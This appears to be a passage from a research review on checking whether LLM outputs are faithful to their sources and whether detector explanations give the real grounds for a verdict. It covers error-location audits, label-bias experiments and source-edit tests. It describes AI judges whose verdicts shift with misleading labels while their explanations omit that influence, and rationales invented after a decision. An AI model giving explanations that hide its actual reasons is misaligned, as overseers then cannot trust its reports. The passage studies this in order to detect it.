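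In a check on 50 sentences, the automatic labels matched the final human labels 76% of the time. The diagnosis was good enough to suggest two repairs. One instructed the orchestrator not to use information without citations, and the other replaced the notes with extracts from the web pages. Each raised the share of claims supported by their citations from about 64.5% to 70%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. Neither repair noticeably changed the quality of the reports.

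### Locating errors in reasoning

*Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Song et al., 2026) used a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, to find mistakes in two other models' written reasoning on difficult exam questions. For each mistake, Astra quoted the faulty text exactly, gave a reason and wrote a minimal replacement. It reported 3,197 errors. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked a random sample of 48, confirmed 42 of them (87.5%) and accepted the replacements for 33 of those 42.

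Unlike checking faithfulness, this task involves no source, so Astra had to judge the reasoning by its own knowledge, which a faithfulness checker should not do. Astra also received only solutions whose final answers were wrong, so it could not raise a false alarm on a correct one. The audit measured how many of the reported errors were real, but not how many errors Astra overlooked. Both models come from OpenAI and may share blind spots, and no person checked the sample.

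In a more independent test of the diagnoses, the researchers cut each solution off just before the error and had the original model continue, either from that point or after Astra's replacement. If the diagnosis is right, the replacement should help. They divided the errors by whether the model repeated the mistake when it answered a short question about that step alone. For repeated mistakes, the replacement raised the share of correct final answers from 6.2% to 11.1%, excluding replacements that revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was more than 22 percentage points for each model, though this is based on only 63 errors. On the harder set, it was under 4 points, probably because the models went on to make other mistakes.

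A similar test for faithfulness would apply the proposed correction and check whether the source then supports the output. Replacing "2015" with "2012" would pass, but replacing it with "2009" would fail, so the test would catch the wrong reason that FINAL's judge accepts.

### Whether an explanation gives the real grounds

An explanation can be correct without being the reason for the verdict. A detector might flag "2015" because dates near the end of a sentence were often wrong in its training data, and then write that the source gives 2012. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes generating a plausible rationale from identifying what led to a decision. Researchers often call an explanation "faithful" if it reflects how the model reached its decision, but "faithful" can also mean supported by a source text.

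A reader can confirm the error in the Osei date from the source passage, however the detector found it, so the difference hardly matters there. It matters more when a detector flags an addition, because no source passage can confirm that the text was added. It also matters to a developer who uses explanations to predict how a detector will behave on other texts.

Ratings of an explanation do not show whether the detector relied on it. Si and colleagues trained their detector, FaithLens, to write an explanation before its verdict, and rewarded explanations that helped a weaker model reach the correct verdict. GPT-4.1 then rated the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness. FaithLens averaged 90.4, compared with 84.1 for GPT-4o and 94.4 for GPT-5.2. Both the reward and the ratings favour explanations that are useful to a reader, whether or not the detector relied on them.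 The ratings also cover only correct verdicts, although a fluent explanation does the most harm when the verdict is wrong.

Another approach is to predict the verdict from the explanation alone. *READER* (2026), a paper on a detector of machine-written text, found that this worked well even after the researchers removed the words that named the verdict. The paper presents this result only as a measure of predictiveness. An explanation that a model made up after deciding could predict the verdict just as well.

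Experiments that change one thing at a time are more informative. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries. The same language model had written both summaries, which had the same meaning in different words. The researchers varied only the labels, which attributed each summary to a language model or to an older type of program. When the researchers corrected misleading labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. An explanation that mentioned only the quality of the summaries would therefore have left out the influence of the labels.

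The judges' explanations also changed when their verdicts did not, but different wording doesn't prove that their reasons were different. In a second procedure, the judges first wrote notes with quotations from the texts and then had to base their scores on those notes alone. They changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. Part of this stability may come from ties, which the judges declared in most cases under this procedure when they saw no labels. Tapwal and colleagues tested which summaries the judges preferred, not whether they could locate errors, and report no confidence intervals.

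A test of the same kind in FINAL replaced true details with false ones. The models' verdicts changed even though the source mentioned neither version. If a model had explained its verdict on a false detail only by the detail's absence from the source, the explanation would have been accurate but incomplete.

The most direct way to test a detector that cites evidence is to edit the source. *ReSS* (2026), which deals with predictions from tabular data, tests explanations for sufficiency and necessity, partly by hiding input features. An explanation is sufficient if the evidence it cites is enough to produce the verdict, and necessary if the verdict depends on that evidence. The table applies these ideas to the Osei source and shows how a detector should respond to each edit if its explanation gives the real grounds for its verdict.

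| Edit to the source | Verdict on "2015" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change "2012" to "2010" | unsupported | the source gives 2010 |
| Change "2012" to "2015" | supported | no error |
| Keep only the first sentence | unsupported | the source gives 2012 |
| Delete "in 2012" | unsupported | the source gives no year |
| Change "40 beds" to "50 beds" | unsupported | the source gives 2012 |

Deleting "2012" from the source is a misleading test if the tester records only the verdict. "2015" is still unsupported after the deletion, so the verdict stays the same even for a detector that relied entirely on "2012". Only the explanation has to change, from a contradiction to a missing detail. Replacing "2012" with "2015" in the source is a clearer test, because a detector that still flags the year can't be relying on the passage it cites.
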